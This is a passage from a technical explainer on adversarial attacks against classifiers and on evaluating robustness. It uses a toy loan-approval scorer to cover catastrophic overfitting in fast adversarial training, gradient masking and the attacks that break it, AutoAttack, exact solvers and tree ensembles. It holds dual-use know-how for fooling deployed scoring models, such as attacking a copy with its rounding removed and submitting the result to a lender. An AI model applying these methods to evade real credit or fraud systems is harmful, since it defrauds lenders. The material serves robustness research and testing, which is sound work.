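| FGSM | 1,996 | 69.2% | 37.3% |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 1,824 | 80.5% | 48.6% |
| LIET | 2,605 | 80.7% | 50.0% |
| PGD | 6,954 | 85.4% | 44.3% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 7,027 | 82.4% | 50.5% |

Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or beat PGD training. LIET leads plain PGD by almost six points, but much of that lead probably comes from weight averaging, which the one-step methods used. The last row is a fairer comparison, and there LIET comes within half a point at 37% of the training time. On Tiny ImageNet, a harder set of photos, LIET scored 19.9% against 19.8% and took 40% of the time.

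The main risk of one-step training is catastrophic overfitting, in which the model learns to resist FGSM but remains vulnerable to stronger attacks. *SORA* (2026) describes robustness to PGD falling to 0% within a few passes through the data, while robustness to FGSM rises quickly. Monitoring training with FGSM alone would therefore show an improvement.

This failure also makes one-step training unpredictable. Pan and Yao found a standard deviation of 25 points in robust accuracy over three runs of one method, ELLE. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a one-step method that reached 49.6% with 1.42 times the computation of FGSM training, compared with about 3.5 times for PGD. When the same recipe used the ordinary FGSM step, training collapsed in one of three runs. One-step training takes little enough computation that a trainer could repeat a failed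 run, provided that a multi-step attack on held-out data reveals the failure. Pan and Yao used ten-step PGD in this way to choose which version of each model to keep.

Another way to save computation is to do less work in each PGD step. Hou, Gao and Liu (2025), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, found that successive steps repeat much of the same work. In an ordinary network, the values in the last layer changed by 38.5% at the first recorded step and by 8.1% at the fourth. Their attack therefore reuses a layer's previous output when its input has barely changed. In adversarial training, it nearly matched PGD's results with under 30% of the computation. That figure counts operations, so the time saved could be smaller.

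### When computation hardly matters

Many models that process financial records are so small that these differences are unimportant. A network with 10,000 weights needs about 10,000 multiplications per forward pass, so 400,000 queries would take about 4 billion. ResNet-50, one of the ImageNet classifiers in AttackBench, needs roughly that many to classify a single photo. Software overhead would make the attack slower than this suggests, but a tester can reduce the overhead by attacking many records at once.

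For such models, the slow part may be outside the network. *CaFA* (2025) timed attacks on small networks for tabular data, one record at a time. Its own attacks, which keep the altered record valid, ran about as fast as PGD. Their notable bottleneck was a solver that adjusts each record to satisfy logical rules, and query counts don't include the time it takes.

Extra steps take little computation here, but they soon stop helping. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) varied the number of steps in CAPGD, a PGD-style attack for tabular data, on models trained with Lending Club loan records. One model's robust accuracy was 9.0% after 5 steps, 6.5% after 20 and 6.9% after 100. A second model's was 3.2%, 1.2% and 1.1% at the same step counts. A third stayed between 53% and 55%. On logistic regression, where one step is already optimal, Niewzwaag and colleagues got identical results from FGSM and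 PGD. A tester with spare time would do better to run a different kind of attack than to add steps to the same one.

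## Why do attacks miss adversarial examples that exist?

A failed attack does not by itself show whether the input has no adversarial example within the budget or the attack missed one. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that this makes defending harder than attacking, because a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, while one successful attack is enough to break the defence.

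### Gradient masking

Attacks commonly miss adversarial examples because gradient masking leaves the attacker with useless gradients. Athalye and colleagues call masking that results from a defence's design "obfuscated gradients" and describe three forms of it.

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the model includes an operation with no useful slope. Suppose the lender rounds both features to the nearest 0.01 before applying the straight scorer. A tiny change in income then leaves the score unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and neither FGSM nor PGD moves. Yet a change of (0.04, −0.04) would still get the loan approved. The remedy, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), runs the real model on the forward pass and replaces the operation with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. Here the attacker can compute the gradient as if the lender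 did no rounding, which gives (3, −4) and lets FGSM work again.

Stochastic gradients come from models that use random numbers when they make a decision. If the lender randomly adds either 0.05 or −0.05 to scaled income before applying the curved scorer, the income gradient at the applicant's record is −3 or 9, so it has the wrong sign half the time. The attacker can average the gradient over many draws and follow the result, which is close to 3. Athalye and colleagues call this method expectation over transformation.

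Vanishing and exploding gradients arise when a defence feeds the output of one computation into the next many times. If each of 100 stages halves the gradient, about 10⁻³⁰ of it is left at the input. The attacker can avoid differentiating through the whole chain by searching over a different variable that produces only inputs the chain leaves unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations whose papers claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. For four of the seven, the table compares the accuracy under attack reported in the original papers with the accuracy under the new attacks.

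| Defence | Source of masking | Reported accuracy | Accuracy under new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding: turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones | Shattered gradients | 50% | 0% |
| Input transformations, such as rebuilding an image from patches of clean images | Shattered and stochastic gradients | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic gradients | 32.8% | 0% |
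| PixelDefend: moves an image towards more typical ones before classifying it | Vanishing gradients | 46% | 9% |

The original evaluation of thermometer encoding already showed signs that its white-box attack was missing adversarial examples. Combined with adversarial training, the defence kept 80% accuracy under that attack but only 67% against adversarial examples made for a different model, although an attacker who can read the parameters should do better than one who cannot. BPDA reduced accuracy to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The encoding had weakened the attack used in training, so the model had learned to resist only a weak attack.

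Another broken defence switches off units of the network at random. Its original evaluation used a single gradient step. An attack that averaged ten gradients at every step reduced its accuracy to 0%.

The two defences that did not depend on masking both used adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the robustness of either below the level claimed for it, and the PGD-trained classifier of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy under attack.

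### The failure of defensive distillation

An earlier defence had failed for a similar reason. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) trained one network and used its probabilities as the labels for a second. During training, both networks divided their scores by a constant, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. The deployed network skipped the division. On one network, the defence reduced an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%.

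The second network had learned scores large enough to be useful after the division, so without the division its probabilities were almost exactly 0 or 1. Papernot and colleagues found that the gradients used by the attack shrank by a factor of 10³⁰. Multiplying the loan scorer's output by 1,000 had the same effect.

*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) reported that defensive distillation also worked against FGSM. The same month, Carlini and Wagner broke the defence in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). They took a standard attack, shrank the network's scores before converting them to probabilities, and made two other minor changes. The modified attack produced the wrong class they had chosen on 96.4% of digit images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. The attacks they published a month later use raw scores,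 and succeeded every time on both distilled and ordinary networks. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original defence and proposed a variant.

### Label leaking

An attack can also help the model by revealing the correct label. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained the photo classifier Inception v3 on FGSM examples. It then classified 76.6% of unaltered images correctly, but between 86.2% and 88.7% of FGSM-altered images, depending on the perturbation budget.

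FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, so the perturbation depends on the label in a simple, predictable way. Suppose scaled incomes in the lender's data are always multiples of 0.1, and the attack changes them by 0.03. It raises the incomes of applicants who would default so that the model approves them, and lowers the incomes of those who would repay. An income of 0.53 therefore belongs to a defaulter and one of 0.47 to someone who would repay. A flexible enough model could learn to classify applicants by the last digit instead of their finances.

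Kurakin and colleagues count a label as leaked when the model correctly classifies the example built with the true label but misclassifies the one built without it. Label leaking disappeared when they used the class the model considered least likely instead of the true label. Accuracy was then 77.3% without an attack and between 72.0% and 73.4% with one. Leaking also disappeared with iterative attacks, probably because their perturbations are more varied. For testing, they recommend replacing the true label with the model's own prediction. With two classes, this remedy is limited because the prediction is the true label on every record the model already classifies correctly.

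Training on the least-likely-class attack avoided label leaking but did not make the model robust. At a budget of 16 out of 255, the trained classifier was right on 73.9% of images under the one-step attack but only 1.5% under the iterative version, compared with 0.7% for an ordinary classifier. Some of the loan models discussed later also score higher under attack than without one.

### Catastrophic overfitting

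Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) named catastrophic overfitting in *Fast is better than free*. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 photos at an L∞ budget of 8/255 and tested them with PGD, using 50 steps and ten restarts.

| One-step training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Start at the original image, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% |
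| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Training took about 12 minutes with the random start. Training on seven-step PGD reached 50.69% but took 69 minutes.

Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start helps by making the training examples more varied. Plain FGSM moves each pixel by the full budget or not at all, so a model may learn to resist only those changes. They supported this by finding that PGD's perturbations on a collapsed model were more often between zero and the full budget.

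In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tested this explanation by training with ten-step PGD and forcing every perturbation to a corner of the allowed region. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD. Variety in the perturbations was therefore unnecessary, provided the attack found a sufficiently damaging corner.

They traced the collapse to a loss of local linearity. Their measure, gradient alignment, is the average cosine between the gradient at an input and the gradient at a random point within the budget:

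$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\cos\bigl(\nabla L(x,y),\,\nabla L(x+\eta,y)\bigr)\bigr],$$

where η is the random change. It equals 1 for a loss that is linear throughout the allowed region. During the collapse it fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch. Accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, and accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%.

The two loan scorers show how training can produce such a model. At a budget of 0.05, FGSM gets the loan approved on the straight scorer by moving to (0.05, −0.05). If training bent the straight scorer into the curved one, the lender would refuse the loan at that point and the training loss would fall. But the lender would still approve the loan at (0.025, −0.05), and PGD would find a record that gets approved.

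In a small network with one convolutional layer, Andriushchenko and Flammarion traced most of the damage to one filter, which had become an edge detector that amplified noise. Setting that filter to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. They could not find such filters in deep networks.

### Attempts to prevent the collapse

A random start only moves the problem to larger budgets. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable budget from 6/255 to 9/255, but robust accuracy was 0% at 10/255. They argue that it helps by shortening perturbations, which keeps the attack where its linear approximation is more accurate. With a budget of ε and a step of 1.25ε, the average L2 length is about 89% of a plain FGSM step's. They then shortened the FGSM step from 8/255 to 7/255 without a random start. With training stopped before any collapse, robust accuracy was 45.35%,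 compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for the full step.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss that penalises low gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse even at a budget of 32/255, but made training about three times slower than FGSM training because it differentiates through a gradient. *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022) simplified the idea and found that adding noise to the image was enough. The benefit came from improved local linearity, which supports their explanation of the collapse.

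Another approach is to respond quickly if the collapse starts. The method in *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) checks for it every 20 batches and switches to PGD training until the model recovers. Other methods described in *SORA* adjust the attack's step size during training, and one does so separately for each example.

Other attacks besides FGSM have this problem. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the same collapse in training with one-step DeepFool, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion found it with two-step PGD at larger perturbation budgets.

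Researchers still disagree about the cause of this collapse. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (Gui, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) attributes it to an imbalance between the attack's optimisation and the model's. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed model has almost completely lost the features that several classes share. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor, in which a model learns to respond to a planted pattern called a trigger. On this view, the FGSM perturbation serves as the trigger, much as in label leaking.

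*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) gives the most detailed record of a collapse. Pan saved a network's weights and their moving average every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy without an attack rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD throughout.

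Pan then moved in a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, but robustness fell by 69% to 77%. Minimising the training loss would therefore barely push the weights back towards the averaged ones. This fits with the model becoming less locally linear. The cosine between the training attack's direction and PGD's fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and accuracy under PGD dropped only after that.

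Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to their moving average whenever validation accuracy under PGD falls by more than a threshold. On CIFAR-10, half the runs collapsed without the resets and none did with them. Robust accuracy averaged 50.45% over four runs. The resets fail with plain FGSM training because the moving average eventually drifts too. They work only with a training method that also penalises differences between the model's scores for original and attacked images, which takes three forward passes per step.

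### When stronger attacks fail

Iterative and optimisation-based attacks can miss adversarial examples even on a model whose designers never intended to hide its gradients. The cross-entropy loss can saturate, as it does on the enlarged loan scorer. Croce and Hein found this on a published CIFAR-10 model, where almost every entry of the loss gradient was exactly zero. APGD with cross-entropy reduced the model's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, while other attacks reduced it to about 40%. Dividing the model's scores by a constant restored the gradient.

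A fixed step size can also stall an attack, as it did on the curved scorer. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes on several robust models. At every step size, the loss tended to level off below the value APGD reached.

An iterative attack with too few steps can be more misleading than a single-step attack. After a catastrophic collapse, Pan's network seemed to improve, scoring 86% under three-step PGD, but ten-step PGD defeated it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* says that attacks on photo classifiers at a budget of 8/255 generally converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, but cites a case that needed a million.

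Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation also have these problems. On the scorer with rounded features, DeepFool would divide by a gradient of length zero. The Carlini-Wagner attack would stay at the original record, because only the size term has a gradient, and it is already at its minimum. AttackBench found that mistakes in an attack's code can also make it fail.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an input as vulnerable if any of them succeeds.

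- APGD with cross-entropy makes one run of 100 iterations, looking for any wrong class.
- APGD with a targeted version of the DLR loss aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn, those with the highest scores on the original input. This loss keeps working where cross-entropy saturates.
- FAB, also aimed at nine classes, is the only minimum-norm attack of the four. It uses gradients of the raw scores and works on some models with masked gradients.
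- Square Attack uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, so it can succeed where the gradient is zero or misleading.

The table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, of four published defences that Croce and Hein tested. The first three classify CIFAR-10 photos and the last classifies handwritten digits.

| Defence | Reported by its authors | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
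|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos A | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| Photos B | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| Photos C | 15.5 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Digits | 89.62 | 90.57 | 90.57 | 93.69 | 88.56 | 88.50 |

FAB found no adversarial examples on the second photo model, whose accuracy was 79.28% with or without the attack, but Square Attack succeeded on most images. On the third model, the gradient-based APGD attacks succeeded on almost all images and Square Attack on relatively few. Across all the models, APGD with the DLR loss was never more than 12 percentage points behind the best attack. The largest gaps for the others were 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for APGD with cross-entropy.

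AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 deterministic models. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight.

The DLR loss is undefined for a model with only two classes, so a lender whose model only approves or refuses cannot use the most dependable of the four attacks. Running APGD on the margin loss instead would at least avoid the problem of saturated cross-entropy.

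Fixed settings also limit what AutoAttack can find. Suppose the lender rounds the features and also rounds the output to "approve" or "refuse". The three gradient-based attacks then have no gradient to use, and Square Attack gets no signal of whether a change has brought the applicant closer to approval. It might still succeed by luck with only two features, but probably not with hundreds. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence, with full knowledge of how it works. Here, an attacker who has read the code can remove both rounding steps from a copy of the model, attack the underlying scorer, and submit the result to the lender's real system.

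Croce and Hein had to make similar changes for randomised models. They averaged 20 gradients per step and left out FAB, whose results lie so close to the boundary that a little randomness can return them to the correct class. They describe AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences. RobustBench, a leaderboard that by 2022 covered more than 120 defences, lists the best known result for each model alongside AutoAttack's. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) lets a program choose the combination of attacks, but it builds them from AutoAttack's components, so a defence that defeats all of those would still need an attack designed for it.

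A standard set of attacks can miss adversarial examples that exist, as happened with the Sabre defence. Its authors tested it with FGSM, two forms of PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and AutoAttack. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) then broke it by correcting one line of code. Sabre's authors replied that they had considered attacks designed specifically against the defence "outside the scope of the paper". They also said that their threat model excluded gradient-free attacks because it covered only attackers who use gradients, although an attacker who can compute gradients can also choose an attack that doesn't use them.

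### How to tell that an attack is failing

Some simple checks can reveal a faulty evaluation without an exact solver. Athalye and colleagues list them, as does *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which warns that a completely ineffective defence may pass them all.

An iterative attack should succeed at least as often as a one-step attack, because it starts with the same information and gets more with each step. If it does worse, it has probably got stuck, used the wrong step size or run out of steps. Plotting the loss after each step helps to distinguish these causes.

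With an unlimited budget, every attack should succeed on every input, because the attacker could replace the whole record with that of someone the lender approves. On images with pixels scaled from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 is enough to turn any picture solid grey, so no model can do better than guessing. FGSM fails this check on the curved loan scorer because it doesn't get the loan approved at any budget.

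Raising the budget should never lower the success rate, since every perturbation allowed under the smaller budget remains available. But on the curved scorer, the L2 version of the one-step attack succeeds only at budgets between about 0.059 and 0.172. At larger budgets it overshoots the approval region because it always uses the whole budget.

Attacks that don't use gradients should rarely succeed where white-box attacks fail. If they do, the gradients are probably masked. The simplest way to check is to sample random points within the budget. On the curved scorer, about 1% of the points within an L∞ budget of 0.05 lead to approval, so a thousand random samples would almost certainly include an adversarial example that FGSM missed. Random sampling is a much weaker check with hundreds of features, because the vulnerable region can be too small to hit by chance. Trying adversarial examples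 made for a similar model is then more informative, as it was for thermometer encoding.

If doubling the number of steps noticeably raises the success rate, the attack had not finished, and the tester should keep adding steps until the rate levels off.

If a model is more accurate under attack than without one, the attack may be leaking labels. Testing should also include an attack that was not used in training, because the training attack does not reveal catastrophic overfitting. Wong and colleagues found that running five steps of PGD on a single batch at the end of each epoch was enough to detect it, though Pan's result suggests that three steps may not be enough.

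Testers should count an input as vulnerable if any attack succeeds on it, rather than report the strongest attack's average. Suppose one attack succeeds only on applicants A and B, and another only on C and D. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 50%, but all four applicants have adversarial examples.

The attack should work on a version of the model with the defence removed, or with its random numbers fixed. If it fails on that version too, the defence cannot be the reason.

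## How close to the nearest point of the decision boundary do the attacks land?

A successful attack may stop just over the decision boundary or far beyond it. Fixed-budget attacks tend to overshoot because they are designed to increase the loss, which keeps rising after the decision has changed. Minimum-norm attacks stop at the boundary.

On the curved loan scorer with an L∞ budget of 0.1, the most damaging change is (0.025, −0.1), which gives a score of 0.2175. Its L2 length is 0.103, about twice that of the shortest change that flips the decision, 0.0495. It points almost exactly along the boundary normal, with a cosine of 0.998.

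### The attacks compared on the curved scorer

The table collects the earlier results. Length means L2 length, and the cosine compares each perturbation with the normal at the nearest boundary point.

| Attack | Change (u, v) | Length | Cosine | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, L∞ budget 0.05 | (0.05, −0.05) | 0.0707 | 0.88 | Refuse |
| One L2 step, smallest budget that works | (0.035, −0.047) | 0.0591 | 0.94 | Boundary |
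| PGD, five steps, L∞ budget 0.05 | (0.03, −0.05) | 0.0583 | 0.97 | Approve |
| DeepFool, before its final stretch | (0.026, −0.046) | 0.0525 | 0.98 | Boundary |
| Carlini-Wagner, c = 0.03 | (0.016, −0.047) | 0.0497 | 1.00 | Approve |
| DDN, six steps | (0.015, −0.047) | 0.0496 | 1.00 | Approve |
| Nearest boundary point | (0.015, −0.047) | 0.0495 | 1.00 | Boundary |

FGSM makes the longest change and still fails, while PGD's successful change is 18% longer than the shortest one.

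PGD's result depends on when it stops and on the budget. A sixth step would shorten the change to 0.0539. If the tester lowers the budget until PGD barely succeeds, the final change has an L∞ size of 0.046, within 1% of the L∞ minimum, so most of PGD's overshoot comes from the budget.

### What each kind of point is good for

Points on the boundary can be used to measure margins, the distances between inputs and the boundary. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020) used DeepFool to measure margins with the input restricted to changes in chosen directions. A lender could measure margins along individual features in the same way. On the curved scorer, the margin is 0.055 along utilisation and infinite along income, because no change in income alone leads to approval. The shortest L2 perturbation also shows the boundary's orientation, as *Optimism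 in the Face of Adversity* (2020) notes.

However, an adversarial point on the boundary can fail against a slightly different model. Suppose a second lender uses the same curved scorer with a constant of −0.23 instead of −0.22. The first lender's nearest boundary point scores −0.01 with the second lender, which refuses the loan. PGD's point scores 0.006, so the second lender approves it. The Carlini-Wagner attack has a confidence setting for this situation.

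Near the decision boundary, the same model can give different results for the same input. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe adversarial inputs that worked on one computer and failed on another because of rounding differences.

Adversarial training usually relies on high-loss points, although *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* includes a network trained on DeepFool's perturbations.

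### How exact solvers find the true distance

Any distance a gradient attack finds on a neural network is an upper bound, since a shorter perturbation may exist. An exact solver determines whether one does by treating the network as a set of equations.

ReLU networks are made of straight pieces, so we can replace the scorer's curve with a single bend, made by one ReLU unit:

$$z = -0.22 + 3u - 4v - 6\max(u-0.025,\,0).$$

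Extra income raises this score until u reaches 0.025 and lowers it afterwards. The unit receives t = u − 0.025 and passes on r = max(t, 0). If t must lie between a negative limit t_min and a positive limit t_max, Tjeng and colleagues describe the unit exactly with a switch b and four inequalities:

$$r \ge t,\qquad r \ge 0,\qquad r \le t_{\max}\,b,\qquad r \le t - t_{\min}(1-b),\qquad b\in\{0,1\}.$$

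When b is 0, the second and third inequalities force r to be 0, and the first then requires t to be 0 or less. When b is 1, the first and fourth force r to equal t, and the second requires t to be 0 or more. Everything except the switch is linear. The result is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers.

To find the L∞ distance, the solver minimises ε while keeping u and v between −ε and ε and requiring z to be at least 0. Income can rise by at most 0.025 with the switch at 0, and must rise by at least 0.025 with the switch at 1. In both cases the smallest workable ε is 0.03625, reached at the bend, (0.025, −0.03625). These are the only two cases, so 0.03625 is the true minimum. FGSM needs a budget of more than 0.07 on the same scorer.

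The L1 norm requires one extra variable per feature to hold the absolute size of that feature's change. The L2 norm makes the objective quadratic, so the solver must be able to handle quadratic objectives.

A network with n switches has up to 2ⁿ cases, but the solver rarely has to examine them all. For a group of cases, it first lets the switches that aren't yet fixed take fractional values. This gives an easier linear problem whose minimum distance is never larger than the true minimum for that group. If it is larger than the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far, the solver can discard the whole group.

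Many units don't need a switch. With a budget of 0.02, income cannot reach the bend, so the unit always outputs zero. One linear calculation then shows that the highest possible score is −0.08, which proves that no adversarial example exists. Tjeng and colleagues look for such units before the main search. They compute rough limits quickly and refine them only for units whose state is still uncertain.

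The number of uncertain units affects solving time more than the size of the network does. Tjeng and colleagues compared two digit classifiers with the same design and 4,804 ReLU units each. On average, one had 121 uncertain units and took 3.5 seconds per image, while the other had 546 and took 136 seconds. A much larger photo classifier had 107,496 units, but only about 1,900 were uncertain, and the solver ran out of time on 0.31% of images. In the worst case, solving time grows exponentially with the number of uncertain units (*Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, 2025).

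An exact solver can miss adversarial examples if it runs out of time. Tjeng and colleagues also tried GLPK, a free solver, on the digit classifier whose true error under attack is 4.38%. GLPK found an adversarial example or an existing misclassification for only 3.50% of images, fewer than the 4.11% found by PGD, and left another 3.8% undecided.

### How large a network can a solver handle?

In 2017, Carlini and colleagues could compute minimum distances to the decision boundary only for a tiny digit classifier with 72 hidden units. Even then, their solver, Reluplex, failed to finish on more than half of the L∞ cases. Tjeng and colleagues' solver found minimum distances 100 to 1,000 times faster.

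By 2025, the annual competition that Kaulen and colleagues describe included an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Judging progress by that size would overstate it, because some of the classifier's tasks allowed changes to only one pixel. The competition's two vision transformers, a newer type of image model, each had fewer than 80,000 parameters and only two or three layers. Their tasks used a budget of 1/255 and a 100-second time limit.

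The winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 tasks in the main part of the competition, proving the required property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. It mostly computes bounds on the network's output and splits the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. For smaller networks it also uses mixed-integer programming.

Each of these tasks checks a single fixed region, but finding a minimum distance takes a series of checks. Ten checks narrow the range of possible distances by a factor of about 1,000, but checks at distances just above and below the true one are likely to be hard. Finding the minimum distance is still difficult even for small networks, and *FormuEvo* (2026) uses this problem to test whether a language model can devise formulations that solvers can solve faster.

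Lenders' networks may be small enough, since a credit-scoring network could easily be the size of the text classifiers used in one set of competition tasks. Those classifiers had 30 inputs, one hidden layer of 128 units and about 4,000 parameters, and the competition allowed 20 seconds per task.

A proof also depends on the solver's code being correct. NeuralSAT, which came second, had five results in the main part that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

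### How far are gradient attacks from the exact answer?

Carlini and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on ten digit images, targeting each of the nine wrong digits in turn. Where the solver finished, the attack's L∞ perturbations were on average about 12% larger than the true minimum, but in many cases the minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the attack's result.

If the attack did badly on an image for one target digit, it often did badly on it for others too. For an image of a 9, the true minimum was between 21% and 47% smaller than the attack's result, depending on the target. In the worst cases, the gradient at first led away from the nearest adversarial example, and the attack ended in a worse local minimum.

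A small initial step in the right direction was enough for gradient descent to find the true minimum. Random steps did not help much, which is unsurprising because with 784 pixels a random step typically has only about 1/28 of its length along any given direction.

Carlini and colleagues also used the solver to check whether adversarial training moves the boundary or only makes attacks less accurate. They compared 35 cases that the solver finished on both an ordinary network and one trained with PGD. Training increased the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. The Carlini-Wagner attack's average excess was about the same on both networks, at 12% and 11%, so training had not made the attack less accurate. However, the minimum distance fell in seven of the 35.

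Tjeng and colleagues measured the gap differently, by counting the vulnerable images that PGD missed. The table covers four digit classifiers of the same design, each trained for the budget shown. The error rates, unlike the last column, include images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack.

| L∞ budget | Error without attack | Error under PGD | True error under attack | Share of vulnerable images PGD found |
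|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |

PGD nearly always succeeded on images whose nearest adversarial example was very close, but its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached the budget. This is probably because adversarial examples then occupy only a small part of the allowed region, so fewer starting points lead to one. Tjeng and colleagues warn that a training method could exploit this by leaving many adversarial examples just inside the budget, which would make a network look robust when tested with PGD.

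PGD can also find an adversarial example without finding the worst one. *E-Globe* (2026) tested it on 100 CIFAR-10 images at budgets of 0.01 and 0.03. PGD took about 0.002 seconds, but its estimates of the worst case often had an optimality gap of more than 0.2, and it gave no valid estimate when it found no adversarial example. The paper's own method solves a nonlinear program and had gaps below 0.005 on all 100 images. A large gap matters little for checking whether the decision can change, but it matters more for training that needs the highest loss.

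### When does the gradient point towards the nearest boundary?

At the nearest L2 boundary point, the perturbation and the gradient of the score point along the same line. An attacker at the original input sees a different gradient. If H is the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes from place to place, then for a score with constant curvature

$$\nabla z(x) = \nabla z(x+\delta^{*}) - H\delta^{*}.$$

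The first gradient is therefore a good guide to the direction of the nearest boundary point if Hδ* is small or changes only the gradient's length. It becomes less reliable as the distance to the boundary grows, and only curvature along the perturbation matters. On the curved scorer, Hδ* is about (−1.76, 0), so the gradient changes from (3, −4) at the applicant's record to (1.24, −4) at the boundary, and the cosine between the two gradients is 0.94.

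The decision boundaries of real networks seem to be flat in most directions and curved in a few. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (2017) measured the boundaries of two image classifiers near natural images and found that most of the principal curvatures, which describe how a surface bends in different directions, were close to zero. The boundaries curved noticeably in the remaining directions.

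Even if most directions are flat, the gradient may not usually be right for an attack, because adversarial perturbations don't point in random directions. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* links the flat directions to networks' resistance to random noise and the highly curved ones to their vulnerability to attacks. An attack may therefore move mainly in the directions where the gradient changes fastest.

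*Robustness of classifiers to universal perturbations* (2017) found a small set of directions in which the decision boundary curved the same way for most of the images tested. It links this to universal perturbations, which are single changes that fool a classifier on many inputs.

How close an attack lands to the nearest point also depends on which way the boundary curves. On the curved scorer, the approval region is bounded by a parabola and bulges towards the refused applicant, so there is only one nearest point. An attacker might instead want the lender to refuse an approved applicant inside the parabola, at u = 0.025, v = −0.0956. The gradient there points along the parabola's axis, and following it reaches the boundary after a distance of 0.05. But the two nearest points on the parabola, one on each side of the axis, are 0.047 away, and the cosine between the gradient and the direction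 to either of them is only 0.71.

DeepFool would stop at the tip of the parabola. Even an attack designed to shorten the perturbation would get no signal to move sideways, because the two sides are symmetrical. A random start would solve the problem with two features, but the attacker might need many random starts with hundreds of features.

*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (2018) notes that neither the score nor the decision boundary of a ReLU network has useful curvature at any single point. Researchers therefore estimate how the boundary bends over a chosen distance, and the result could change with that distance.

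### Tree ensembles

Many credit and fraud models are tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether utilisation is below a threshold, and outputs a number. Random forests train their trees separately, while boosted ensembles train each new tree to correct the errors of the previous ones.

A tree ensemble's score changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack no direction to follow. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found that estimating gradients from small changes in the score barely worked either. Square Attack, which needs no gradients, was highly effective against the paper's boosted trees.

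An invented example shows how an exact solver can attack a tree ensemble. A lender uses two trees and approves a loan if their outputs add up to more than zero.

| Tree | Condition | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | v below −0.03 | +1 |
| A | Otherwise | −2 |
| B | v below −0.06 | +2 |
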